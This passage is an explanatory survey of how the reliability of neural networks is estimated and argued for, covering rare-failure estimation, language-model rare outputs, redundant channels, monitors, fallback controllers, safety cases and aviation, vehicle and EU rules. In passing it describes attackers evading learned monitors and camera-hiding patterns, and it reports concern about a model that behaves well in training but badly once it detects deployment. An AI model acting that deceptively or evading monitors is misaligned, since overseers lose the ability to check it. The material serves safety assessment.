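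Repeating the procedure won't reveal the mistake, because the runs all miss the same region and so agree closely with one another. Webb and colleagues report very small variation between 30 runs, which is evidence that the estimate is repeatable but not that the runs found every region of failures. A tester can learn more by starting from known failures, such as those an attack has found, and checking whether the procedure reaches the same regions. The method would not work at all on the door controller described earlier, with one bad pattern in a million, if the controller's only output were "open" or "stay shut", because there would be no score to guide the search toward failures.

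If the procedure finds a failing input, anyone can confirm the failure by running the model on it, but a report of zero failures can't be checked this way.

### Training against most perturbations

Robey and colleagues also train models for probabilistic robustness. For each image, their algorithm draws random perturbations and reduces the average loss over the fraction ρ of them with the highest loss. This is close to adversarial training when ρ is very small, and it is ordinary training with random noise when ρ is 1.

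One theorem concerns two classes that form overlapping bell-shaped clouds in d dimensions. For any fixed ρ above zero, the best linear classifier's failure rate under the probabilistic definition exceeds the lowest possible ordinary failure rate by an amount that shrinks like 1/√d. At ρ = 0 the gap doesn't shrink. It shrinks for ρ above zero because, again, a random change in many dimensions hardly moves an input towards the boundary. But this also means that probabilistic robustness demands little more than ordinary accuracy in this task.

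A second theorem shows that allowing some tolerance can reduce the number of training examples needed. For any ρ₀ below one half, there is a family of classifiers for which worst-case learning needs a number of examples proportional to log₂(1/ρ₀), while learning with any tolerance from ρ₀ to 1 − ρ₀ needs only a constant number, as in ordinary learning. If ρ₀ is one in a million, log₂(1/ρ₀) is about 20. The family depends on ρ₀, so the theorem does not show that neural networks trained on photographs achieve this reduction.

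Their CIFAR-10 results, with changes of up to 8/255 per pixel value, show what the training does in practice:

| Training | Accuracy on ordinary images | Accuracy under attack | Images with at least 99% of random perturbations classified correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.38% | 1.25% | 79.17% |
| Adversarial (projected gradient descent) | 84.38% | 47.07% | 82.32% |
| Probabilistic | 93.82% | 0.71% | 88.55% |

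Probabilistic training barely reduced ordinary accuracy and performed best against random noise, but it gave no protection against an attacker. On MNIST, it left 26% accuracy under attack, compared with 94% after adversarial training. The strictest tolerance in these experiments still allowed failure on 1% of perturbations, far more than safety standards allow.

*PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared 13 training methods using 229 models and seven datasets. Adversarial training usually improved robustness to random perturbations more than methods designed for that purpose did, and it also improved robustness to attacks. The specialised methods were more accurate on ordinary images and had a smaller gap between training and test performance.

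This seems to contradict the table above, but that may be partly because the measures count different things. The table's last column counts an image as a failure if the model got it wrong before anyone altered it. Dividing that column by ordinary accuracy gives about 98% for adversarial training and 94% for probabilistic training, which reverses their order. For a safety case, the figure in the table is usually more relevant, since an error on an unaltered image can also injure someone.

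### Guaranteed ranges for a probability

Some verifiers can calculate a failure probability without the risk of missing a region where the model fails. The small two-input network from the previous section fails for some changes of up to 0.3 around the input (0.5, 0.4), so no worst-case guarantee holds there. If every change within that limit is equally likely, the second input x₂ is uniformly distributed between 0.1 and 0.7. A verifier can cut this range into six equal slices and prove that the network is right throughout the upper five, so the failure probability is at most 1/6. The verifier then halves the remaining slice and proves that the network fails everywhere below x₂ = 0.15 and nowhere above it, which makes the probability exactly 1/12.

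*Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) automates this kind of calculation. Its program samples inputs to locate the boundary between safe and unsafe outputs, then decides where to divide the inputs using regression trees, which split a space by a series of yes-or-no questions. It refines the parts until the guaranteed range for the probability is narrow enough. *BaB-prob* (2025) splits on whether hidden units are on or off, much as ordinary branch and bound does. Its main experiments involved proving that a network keeps its answer, by the required margin, with at least 95% probability when Gaussian noise alters a correctly classified input. Like exact verification, these methods are hard to apply to large networks.

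Both kinds of result can apply to perturbations of a single input. A tester can use a hypothesis test to make a claim about the whole operating distribution. An input is fragile here if more than one in a thousand random perturbations of it cause a failure. To show that at most one input in a thousand is fragile, the tester draws inputs from the operating distribution and tries 6,900 random perturbations on each. A fragile input has at most a 0.1% chance of passing all of them. If about 3,000 inputs all pass, she can make the claim with 95% confidence. The test takes about 21 million runs of the model.

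The tester could use only 3 million runs by trying one perturbation on each of 3 million inputs. If none failed, the result would support a limit of one failure per million input–perturbation pairs. That limit would also mean that at most one input in a thousand is fragile, since a larger share would push the failure rate above it. But she would need 3 million labelled inputs instead of 3,000, and labels are usually harder to get than computing time.

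### Rare outputs of language models

Language models pose an additional problem because text is discrete, which makes small random steps between sentences hard to define. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) studied a controlled version of the task with three small models of one, two and four layers. The inputs were strings of random tokens (words or pieces of words) from eight distributions, such as English words or fragments of Python code. The rare event was that the model assigned a particular token the highest probability of coming next.

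"Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models" measured the true probabilities by running each model on 2³² inputs, about 4.3 billion, and chose target tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. It then gave each estimation method only 65,536 runs, in which plain sampling would usually never produce the target token.

Two of the methods use importance sampling, which draws inputs from a different distribution where the event is more common. If an input has probability 10⁻⁹ under the original distribution and 10⁻³ under the new one, it counts as 10⁻⁶ of an occurrence each time it is drawn and triggers the event. Averaging these weighted counts over all samples gives the event's true probability in the long run, but the methods still have to find inputs that trigger the event.

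Quadratic logit decomposition estimates the probability of a rare output without searching for inputs that produce it. It divides the model's final internal state on each input into a part that points towards the target token and a remainder. It then combines the first part from each input with the remainder from every input, so that n inputs yield n² states, and counts how many would produce the token. The estimate is accurate if the two parts are independent, which they may not be. Wu and Hilton motivate this approach with a model that outputs a cryptographic hash of its input. Nobody could find an input that produces a chosen hash, but the hash's probability is easy to estimate by treating the outputs as random.

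In their tests, importance sampling beat quadratic logit decomposition, which beat a simple Gaussian extrapolation. Their error measure was

p/q − ln(p/q) − 1,

where p is the true probability and q the estimate. An estimate ten times too low costs 6.7 and one ten times too high costs 1.4, a sensible asymmetry for safety. However, many raw estimates were zero, for which the error is infinite. Wu and Hilton therefore adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to known probabilities of other tokens. Someone estimating a truly rare failure has no known probabilities to fit.

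*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) repeated the comparison with an error measure that stays finite at zero. It also adapted multilevel splitting to language models by moving through the model's internal states instead of its text. When the measure penalized over- and underestimates about equally, splitting did best on the one- and four-layer models and tied with quadratic logit decomposition on the two-layer model. When the measure penalized underestimates much more, quadratic logit decomposition did better than splitting because quadratic logit decomposition tends to overestimate.

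The errors are large either way. Their spread across tokens ranged from 0.6 to 3.1 orders of magnitude, depending on the method and setting. Parulekar and Liu traced some severe underestimates to the distribution they had fitted to the internal states, whose tails did not match the real ones. Some internal states that the sampler reaches may not correspond to any text. Parulekar and Liu treat the estimates as diagnostic evidence, not as a certificate, and their experiments cover only tiny models and single tokens.

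### Forecasting from a small sample

Developers of large models often want to know whether a behaviour that never appeared in a test of a thousand requests will appear among a million. A model that refuses a request once might comply on another try, so *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) measures the probability of the unwanted output for each request, then extrapolates from the highest of these probabilities.

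Each request has some probability of eliciting the behaviour. Let Q(n) be the value that only one request in n exceeds. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, suggests that −ln Q(n) often falls as a power of n. Suppose Q(100) is 10⁻⁶ and Q(1,000) is 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4, for a tenfold increase in n. If this pattern continues, Q(n) will be about 10^−2.7 at 10,000 requests and 10^−1.8, or about 1.7%, at 100,000. The actual procedure fits the power law to the ten highest values in the test, rather than to two points as in this example.

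To check the forecasts, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 requests for information about each of 19 dangerous substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000 requests, mostly measured as the probability of one specific harmful answer. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time, and were too low 34% of the time. Forecasts from a simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the requests, were too low 72% of the time.

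The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72%, the remaining 28% must have been wrong by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. In a smaller test that sampled whole answers, the average error was only 0.17 orders of magnitude. The method seems useful for deciding what to investigate before release, but a single forecast is weak evidence that a behaviour will stay rare. The tests covered deployments at most a thousand times larger than the sample, whereas popular models answer billions of requests.

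### The choice of distribution

All these estimates depend on a chosen distribution, but an attacker doesn't draw inputs from it. In the earlier example of the 3s and 7s, multilevel splitting could in principle correctly measure the tiny failure rate under coin-toss noise, but an attacker who follows the signs of the weights would still succeed every time. Webb and colleagues accept this objection and say that against an effective adversary, the distance to the nearest counterexample may matter more than how common counterexamples are.

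The estimate still limits the failure rate when the distribution of inputs shifts moderately. If no input is more than c times as likely in use as in the chosen distribution, the failure rate in use is at most c times the estimate. For example, suppose 5% of the test driving was in fog and a new route is always foggy. If the fog and the roads are otherwise similar, c is 20, and an estimate of one in a billion becomes a limit of one in 50 million.

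Wu and Hilton are concerned about a model that behaves well in training but badly once it detects that it is in use. They suggest choosing an input distribution wide enough to give some probability to every input the model could meet, then estimating whether a catastrophic output has a nonzero probability. They add that the definition of catastrophe must be strict enough that the model cannot produce one by accident on a meaningless input.

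Ruling out adversarial examples this way is difficult because the estimate would have to be extremely small. With the vocabulary of 48,262 tokens used in the experiments, there are about 10¹⁴⁰ possible strings of 30 tokens. If all are equally likely, a single dangerous string has a probability of about 10⁻¹⁴⁰, but an attacker who finds it can send it every time. Sampling cannot rule out such a string. A calculation from the model's internal structure might, but no method tested in the experiments comes close to doing so.

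Testers who don't know the distribution of perturbations can also consider several and report the worst result. *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* (2025) proposes a conservative estimator of risk for this case. Any such approach has to restrict which distributions it considers. Otherwise the worst distribution puts all its probability on a failing perturbation, and the estimated failure rate is 100% wherever an adversarial example exists.

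The methods therefore suit hazards that do not respond to the model, such as sensor noise, vibration and weather, provided that engineers can measure how often each condition occurs. Even then, the estimate is only as good as their knowledge of rare conditions. A sensor that takes 1,000 readings a second produces 86 million a day. If none of them shows a glitch and the readings are independent, the 3/n rule gives an upper bound on the glitch rate of about 3.5 in 100 million. An estimate of one failure in a trillion from a smooth noise model is then unjustified unless the sensor's physics rules out glitches or the system handles them safely. Weather is harder to measure, because fog can last for days and ten years of records may contain only a few hundred separate episodes.

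A low estimated failure rate under random noise is not evidence that a model is safe against a motivated attacker. Requests to a public language model fall somewhere between random noise and deliberate attack. Jones and colleagues made forecasts that can apply to many users who keep sending the same kinds of request, but they did not study users who change their approach after each refusal.

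## Arguing that a system containing a model is safe enough to deploy

A model's wrong output injures someone only if the rest of the system acts on it and nothing else prevents the harm. An assessor therefore has to judge the whole system, which may fail much less often than its model, or more often. The National Academies show a typical self-driving car with eight vision components, each for a particular sensor or task. If each component fails on one input in 1,000, the failures are independent, and any one of them can cause an accident, the combined failure rate is about 0.8% per input, eight times that of a single component.

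### Two channels and their shared failures

Redundancy lowers the failure rate by giving a system more than one way to get the right answer. Suppose a vehicle has two channels, each consisting of a sensor and the software that interprets it, and brakes if either channel reports an obstacle. Each channel misses one obstacle in 1,000. If the misses are independent, both channels miss one obstacle in a million.

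Now suppose that a tenth of each channel's misses have a cause that affects both. These shared misses occur once in 10,000 obstacles. The remaining misses coincide less than once in a million, so the vehicle misses about one obstacle in 10,000, a hundred times more than the independent calculation predicts. For two channels with failure rate p, of which a fraction β is shared, the joint failure rate is

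βp + (1 − β)²p².

The first term is larger unless β is below about p, meaning here that fewer than one miss in a thousand is shared. Adding a third channel subject to the same causes would reduce only the second term, which is already negligible.

Two channels can fail together even if they share no parts. Suppose 1% of obstacles appear in fog and the rest in clear air, and each channel misses 5% of obstacles in fog and 0.05% in clear air. Each channel then misses about one in 1,000 overall. Even if their misses are independent within each kind of weather, both miss the same obstacle about once in 40,000, because fog makes both channels worse at once.

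Developers can look for shared failures by running both channels on the same test. With 100,000 obstacles, each channel will miss about 100. The expected number of joint misses is 0.1 if the misses are independent and 10 if a tenth are shared, so a fairly small test can expose strong dependence. It can't establish independence, because even with no joint misses in 100,000 obstacles, the upper limit on the joint miss rate is 3 in 100,000, which is 30 times the rate expected under independence.

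Redundancy can also increase one kind of error while reducing another. A vehicle that brakes when either channel reports an obstacle will brake for the false alarms of both, and needless braking can cause accidents too. If it brakes only when both report one, it has fewer false alarms but misses everything that either channel misses. Three channels with a majority vote reduce both kinds of error, but again only to the extent that their failures are independent.

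### Similar models and different sensors

Two neural networks trained on similar photographs are a poor choice for the two channels. Adversarial examples made for one often fool the other, so under such an attack the pair can fail nearly as often as one network alone. Even if few examples transfer, an attacker who has both models can search for an image that fools both.

Combining different kinds of sensors makes the attacker's task harder. The National Academies give the example of adding radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, to ordinary cameras. A printed pattern that hides a person from a camera has little effect on the time a radar pulse takes to return, so the attacker would also have to deceive the radar.

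The channels may still share a power supply, a mounting bracket that a collision can bend, or the software that combines their reports. According to the National Academies, this software may itself be a trained model, which can fail even when both sensors work. Training can also link the channels in a less obvious way. If people label lidar data by looking at the matching camera images, anyone they overlook in the images will be missing from the labels for both channels.

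A channel without learning avoids that problem. For example, a fixed rule can make a vehicle brake whenever radar detects something within six metres. Engineers can specify the rule exactly and check that the program follows it. But the rule will also stop the vehicle for a drifting sheet of metal foil, and it may miss objects that reflect radar weakly. Developers use a trained model because simple rules are bad at such distinctions, so a non-learned channel is usually cruder than the model it protects.

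### Monitors that watch the input

A monitor is meant to detect inputs that the model can't handle, so that the system can ignore the model's answer. If a model fails on one input in 1,000 and the monitor catches 90% of those failures, the system fails on one input in 10,000, provided that whatever takes over from the model is safe.

Such a monitor needs a low false-alarm rate as well as a high detection rate. At ten images a second, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per image would interrupt the system 36 times an hour. To measure the detection rate, the developers also need many examples of failure. If the model fails 100 times in a test and the monitor catches every failure, the 95% upper confidence limit on the share it misses is still about 3%.

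Some monitors are simple programs that check, for example, whether the picture is too dark or whether the camera has sent the same frame twice. These checks are dependable but cover only faults that someone has anticipated. To detect an unfamiliar object, developers normally use a novelty detector, which compares the model's internal representation of a new input with its representations of the training data.

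The National Academies explain why this can fail. Training teaches a network to represent only the differences that help with its task. For example, a network that learned to tell lemons from limes by colour never needed to represent texture, because its training fruit all had much the same texture. It may therefore represent a yellow tennis ball as it would an ordinary lemon. A novelty detector that uses this representation will miss the ball for the same reason that the classifier mislabels it. The monitor's failures then coincide with the model's, so multiplying their failure rates is as misleading as it was for two similar cameras.

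Attackers can also defeat learned monitors by searching for an input that fools the classifier without triggering the monitor's alarm. Carlini and Wagner used this approach to evade the ten detection methods they tested. An attacker who only wants to disrupt the system has an easier task, because she can trigger the alarm deliberately.

### Limits on where the system operates

Developers can also restrict a system to its operational domain, the conditions they designed and tested it for. A car might drive itself only on motorways, in daylight and in good weather. The restriction removes difficult inputs, but the system must detect when it has left the domain. In the National Academies' example, the car uses satellite positioning to identify the road, and a camera to check the light and look for fog. If a trained model interprets the camera images, this check will sometimes be wrong too.

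To train such a check, developers collect examples of all the ways the system could leave its domain, so that the examples surround the domain. They then make the alarm sensitive enough to catch essentially every departure without raising too many false alarms. The committee considers this easier to evaluate than novelty detection, but the measured error rate is still reliable only if the examples represent the departures that happen in use.

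Physical barriers, where they are possible, are more reliable than software that has to recognise its domain. A fence around a factory yard keeps a vehicle inside whether or not its software recognises the yard. But a fence doesn't keep out new kinds of object. Public roads and many other places where developers want to use these systems are what the National Academies call open worlds, in which new vehicles or new diseases appear even within the permitted domain.

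When the system is unsure, it can often reduce the risk before giving up. If a car can't identify an object 100 metres ahead, it can slow down and approach until the camera gets a better view. This works only if the model's uncertainty is calibrated, meaning that answers it gives with 99% confidence are right 99% of the time. Developers calibrate a model on data that should match the data it will meet in use, so its confidence can be misleading if the operating distribution changes.

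### A simple controller that can take over

A fallback controller is a simple program that overrides the model when the system approaches danger. The model can be as complicated as its developers like, because the safety argument depends on the fallback.

For example, a delivery cart might travel at up to 3 metres per second, with brakes that respond after half a second and then slow it by 3 metres per second every second. At top speed, it covers 1.5 metres before the brakes act and another 3²/(2 × 3) = 1.5 metres while braking, so it takes 3 metres and 1.5 seconds to stop. A person walking towards it at 1.5 metres per second covers 2.25 metres in that time. If the fallback brakes whenever anyone is within 5.25 metres, the cart will stop before it reaches her.

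This is a worst-case guarantee that doesn't require anyone to verify the model. The calculation holds for every command the model could issue, including one caused by an adversarial example, as long as the fallback can override it.

The safety argument also depends on facts outside the calculation. The fallback needs its own measurement of distance, because if both programs share one camera, a person hidden from it is hidden from both. If wet ground halves the braking force, the cart would need 4.5 metres and 2.5 seconds to stop, and the safe distance would be 8.25 metres. A fallback set to brake at 5.25 metres would start too late, even if its program worked as specified.

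Some systems have no simple safe action. A cart can stop almost anywhere, but a car that stops in a motorway lane creates a hazard, and an aircraft in flight can't stop. The fallback in such systems has to keep controlling the vehicle, which makes it more complicated and harder to verify. It may contain a small neural network if engineers can prove the required properties, as they have for some of the ACAS Xu networks.

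Developers sometimes rely on a person to take over when the system fails, but someone who has watched it work correctly for months may have only a second or two to notice the failure. The National Academies note that a human controller can lose track of the situation or miss the signs of danger. EASA (2026), the European Union's aviation safety agency, warns that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough. It expects that person to have a workable role, with training, alerts and a way to override the system.

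### A short safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Suppose a cart carries parts between buildings on a fenced factory site. Its camera sends images to a trained obstacle detector, and a separate radar uses a fixed rule. If either detects a person within the safe distance, a simple controller applies the brakes.

The factory will accept one collision with a person per million operating hours. People step into the cart's path about once in ten hours, so the cart may hit someone in at most one encounter in 100,000. The developers use dummies to stage 3,000 encounters for each channel, and neither channel misses any. By the 3/n rule, each channel's failure rate is at most one in 1,000 encounters, with 95% confidence.

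If the channels fail independently at that rate, they will both miss one person in a million, ten times better than the target. But if a tenth of their misses are shared, they will both miss one in 10,000, ten times worse than the target. The cart meets its target only if less than about 0.9% of the misses are shared, which the two separate tests don't show.

The developers could assume that the two channels fail independently because their sensors are so different. They could also test both channels together, which requires 300,000 staged encounters without a joint miss. Ten carts running day and night, each staging one encounter a minute, would need three weeks. That is a lot of work for a factory cart, but the developers would no longer have to assume independence, because they would have measured how the channels perform together.

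| Claim | Support | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| People enter the cart's path at most once in ten hours | Test: records from the site | New working hours or a new route |
| Both channels miss the same person in at most 1 of 100,000 encounters | Test: 300,000 staged encounters without a joint miss | Real people who crouch, carry boards or otherwise differ from the dummies |
| If either channel reports a person in time, the cart stops before reaching her | Proof: the stopping-distance calculation | Worn brakes, or a person who is running |
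| The cart stays inside the fence, below 3 metres per second and on dry ground | Design: a fence, a speed limiter and a moisture sensor | A failed sensor, or a puddle it doesn't detect |
| The model on the cart is the one that passed the test | Design: locked software and a record of versions | An update without a new test |
| Nobody deliberately hides people from the sensors | Assumption about attackers | A saboteur, or a prank |

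The weakest row limits the whole argument. A proof about stopping distance doesn't help if neither channel reports the person. If an argument relies on two separate limits that each hold with 95% confidence, the confidence that both hold may be only 90%.

A robustness certificate for the camera's model would add little to this case. It could show that small sensor noise doesn't change the model's answer on certain test images, but the joint test already includes the real camera's noise. The certificate would be more useful if the joint test were too expensive to run and noise were one of the main causes of failure.

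### Why accident probabilities do not apply to attacks

The last row of the table has no number. Suppose someone makes a jacket with a pattern that hides its wearer from the camera. The camera's failure rate is then 100% for the wearer, and only the radar protects them. If the radar misses one person in 1,000 and everyone on the site wears the jacket, the cart will hit someone about once in 10,000 hours, which is 100 times the target rate. An attacker who also finds a way to defeat the radar can cause a collision on every attempt.

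Accident analysis multiplies the probabilities of independent events to estimate how likely they are to occur together. But an attacker looks for the combination that causes harm and brings it about, so the probability of it occurring by chance no longer matters. The attacker can also choose when to act. If the radar misses one person in 1,000 on average, but mostly people who crouch, that average doesn't protect against an attacker who knows to crouch.

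The frequency of attacks is also hard to estimate. Weather records are a reasonable guide to how often it will rain, but ten years without an attack may only mean that nobody has looked for a weakness. Players had used the Go program KataGo for about three years before researchers published a reliable way to beat it, after which anybody could learn the method. Attackers, unlike the weather, also change what they do in response to safeguards.

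People can estimate how often some kinds of deliberate harm will happen. Shops forecast theft, and road authorities can predict how many signs they will have to replace. These forecasts work because many people act separately and their methods change slowly. They could justify a failure rate for casual vandalism of road signs, but they are little help in predicting an attack that nobody has tried yet and that could spread within a day.

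A safety case can still make a conditional claim about attackers. For the cart, the developers might claim that an attacker who can change only what the camera sees can't raise the failure rate above the radar's. This claim needs evidence that the change doesn't affect the radar and that the attacker can't time the attack for moments when the radar fails. The site then has to use locks or supervision to stop people from changing anything else, so the argument again depends on the threat model.

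### What developers cannot check before deployment

The National Academies conclude that the validity of trained components depends on assumptions that nobody can check before deployment, especially when the components are meant to detect novel inputs or recognise that the system has left its operational domain. For the components to be valid, the training data would have to vary in every important way that future inputs will.

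Developers can test a novelty detector by keeping some kinds of object out of its training data. Suppose the cart's developers leave out wheelchairs, ladders and dogs, and the detector then flags 95% of 10,000 images of them. With that many images, the test gives an accurate detection rate for those three kinds, but it gives almost no information about how often the detector would flag any other kind, such as a worker in a mascot costume.

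The committee also finds that current trained components do not meet safety-critical standards. They depend on statistical assumptions that give little weight to rare events, and they can't guarantee consistent performance in all operating conditions. The committee says developers must redesign them to keep a verified level of accuracy throughout the operational domain. Formal proofs do not yet scale to large networks, so verification must rely on testing.

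Its proposed approach starts with a catalogue of scenarios, such as turning right across a pedestrian crossing, and sets an accuracy target for each. This prevents good results in common conditions from hiding bad ones in rare conditions. However, nobody can prove that the catalogue is complete, and testing each scenario separately takes many more tests. With 200 scenarios and a limit of one failure per 1,000 inputs in each, the developers need 600,000 tests without a failure.

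These findings concern components, so a system could still be safe with an unreliable model inside it. But they weaken any safety case in which the monitor is also a trained model. The committee wants such systems to detect new kinds of object during use, collect data on them and retrain. That seems unavoidable in an open world, but it means the most important evidence arrives after deployment, and each retrained model needs its own tests.

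### Evidence in aviation

In *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, engineers at three aerospace companies, explain why the usual evidence for flight software doesn't suit neural networks. Engineers normally trace each line of code to a written requirement and check that their tests exercise the whole program. But a single test can exercise every neuron in a network, so complete coverage proves almost nothing.

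EASA's approach is learning assurance, which extends the usual checks to the training data and the learning process. As Bezzecchi and colleagues describe it, an applicant must document where the data came from and show that they suit the operational domain. The applicant must also measure performance on independent data, test the effect of small disturbances, and show that moving the model to the aircraft's computer has not worsened its performance. EASA also asks for a numerical bound on how much worse the model may do on new inputs. Bounds from learning theory are usually useless for large networks, so in practice this evidence is likely to come mainly from held-out tests.

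EASA will initially accept only models that finish training before use and learn from labelled examples. For now, it excludes even these models from software at assurance levels A and B, the two highest, regardless of test evidence. These levels cover functions whose failure could be catastrophic or hazardous.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) decides case by case. An early example is a small Collins Aerospace network that recommends a cruising altitude. The pilot decides whether to follow the advice, so the function is rated level D, a low criticality. The FAA and the company agreed what evidence the network needed, including a description of its operational domain and test results. Starting with a low-criticality function lets both sides learn, but experience at level D is weak evidence of how a network would perform at level A, the most critical level.

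EASA was still developing its rules in late 2026. It published a proposal for detailed specifications on trustworthy AI in November 2025 and a third draft of its technical guidance on 3 June 2026. The draft extends the guidance to reinforcement learning and operations without a human present, and EASA (2026) took comments on it until 12 August. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reported that a second proposal, applying the specifications to each area of aviation, would follow in 2026.

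The industry standard for airborne machine learning, ED-324/ARP6983, was apparently unfinished too. The two bodies writing it, SAE International and EUROCAE (2025), set a target date of June 2026 in their committee slides, but EUROCAE's own list gave 31 December 2026.

### Road vehicles and functional safety

Cars need a different kind of evidence because many dangerous situations involve no broken part. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that arise when a system works as designed but meets a situation beyond its abilities, or when people misuse it in a foreseeable way. For example, a car's camera may work perfectly, but its detector may miss an overturned lorry because there were none in its training data. The standard complements ISO 26262, which covers malfunctions.

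*Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024) directly addresses trained models. It describes properties that developers can use to argue that a vehicle poses no unreasonable risk, and it covers inadequate outputs as well as design errors and random hardware faults. It is a publicly available specification, which ISO can issue faster than a full international standard. ISO marked it for revision in February 2026, but the 2024 edition remained in print.

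UL 4600 requires a safety case for an autonomous product. The third edition, from 2023, added autonomous lorries. According to the National Academies, developers must support every claim with evidence and reasoning, from design decisions to tests and safeguards. A safety case suits systems that combine a model with other protections, because developers must write down how the parts support one another. A reviewer still has to decide whether the evidence is good enough.

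Deliberate attacks are a recent addition to the discussion. In *Comments on AI-09-06 (consolidated reference document)* (2026), a document from UNECE, the UN body that develops international vehicle regulations, France supported keeping adversarial input manipulation on a draft list of AI risks. The list was still under negotiation on 1 June, the date of the comments.

The current document for safety equipment in general is ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence. Functional safety and AI systems* (2024). As a technical report, it informs developers but doesn't set requirements. It covers both models inside a safety function and conventional safety functions that protect a system containing a model, like the cart's fallback. Its suggested measures include redundancy, diversity and supervision that keeps a system within safe limits.

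The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), an identical edition of the report, distinguishes models by how well people understand what they represent. Developers can show that a model is compatible with existing safety requirements when a known scientific relationship links its inputs to its outputs, but this is hard when no such relationship is known, as with most image classifiers. The report also warns that a model that keeps learning in use gradually moves away from the behaviour its developers tested.

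A successor that will contain requirements, TS 22440, is in preparation. DIN, the German standards body, lists a first part that covers processes, methods and system designs. BSI, its British counterpart, says the series will include general considerations on how security threats affect safety. The third part, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, contains examples. It was still a committee draft when its comment period closed on 11 April 2026.

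### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life (Article 15). Providers must state the system's accuracy in its instructions for use. They can achieve robustness through redundancy, including backup plans, and must take measures against adversarial examples where appropriate.

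Article 15 of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act sets no maximum failure rate and does not specify whether a provider needs a proof or a test. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) notes that machine-learning research uses "robustness" to cover both unwanted changes in output caused by an attacker and those that arise without one. Article 15, however, deals with adversarial examples under cybersecurity. A provider who reports only accuracy on noisy images has therefore addressed just part of the article.

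Technical standards are meant to supply the detail. The draft European standard prEN 18282, *Artificial intelligence*, covers measures to prevent, detect and respond to attacks on high-risk systems, including adversarial examples. The duties do not apply yet. *The National Law Review* reported in "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (July 2026) that an amendment had postponed them to 2 December 2027 for some high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for others.

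The EU AI Act applies to aircraft indirectly, by amending the EU's aviation law. EASA wrote its 2025 proposal in response to the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, so an aircraft manufacturer will meet those requirements through EASA's rules.

### Is a probabilistic guarantee enough?

People who favour deployment can cite the National Academies, which say that no engineered system is free of risk and that setting the tolerable risk too low can hold back innovation. Human drivers and radiologists don't have to prove that they will never make a mistake. If a model makes half as many dangerous errors as the people it would replace, waiting for a worst-case guarantee means accepting twice as many dangerous errors in the meantime. EASA also recognises that some uses of AI reduce existing risks in ways that conventional methods can't.

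This argument is strong when the comparison is fair. The model and the people must face the same cases, and the count must include errors that people would have caught. The argument also assumes that the future will resemble the period when the failure rates were measured.

The main objection is that copies of a model fail together. When a tired driver makes a mistake, other drivers on the same road may still react correctly. But a pattern on a sign that fools a model may fool every passing car that runs that model, and anyone can print the pattern again elsewhere. If the software takes inputs over a network, an attack could reach every copy within minutes.

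Suppose human drivers would injure 1,000 people a year in some region, and self-driving cars would injure 500 by accident. The cars remain the safer choice unless attacks injure more than 500 people a year. For the reasons given above, the fleet's accident record can't show that attacks on this scale are unlikely, though they may seem so for most of the world's roads. Many injuries on one day could also overwhelm hospitals that would cope with the same number spread over a year.

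Supporters may reply that a manufacturer can correct every copy at once, which is impossible with human drivers. This helps if somebody notices the attack quickly and a correction exists. KataGo's developer retrained the program after researchers published their attack, but new attackers beat the retrained versions. The manufacturer could instead switch off the whole fleet, which is acceptable for delivery carts but much less so for equipment that a hospital depends on.

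Much of the disagreement is therefore about how much harm a single bad output can do. A probabilistic guarantee seems sufficient for the cart behind its fence, because its radar and low speed reduce the harm and few people have access to the site. The case is much weaker for a car that depends on one camera model and drives past signs that anyone can alter. Manufacturers could reduce the danger by installing different models in different cars, so that one pattern fools fewer of them. But a pattern that fools one model can also fool others, which limits how much this would help, and each model would need its own tests.
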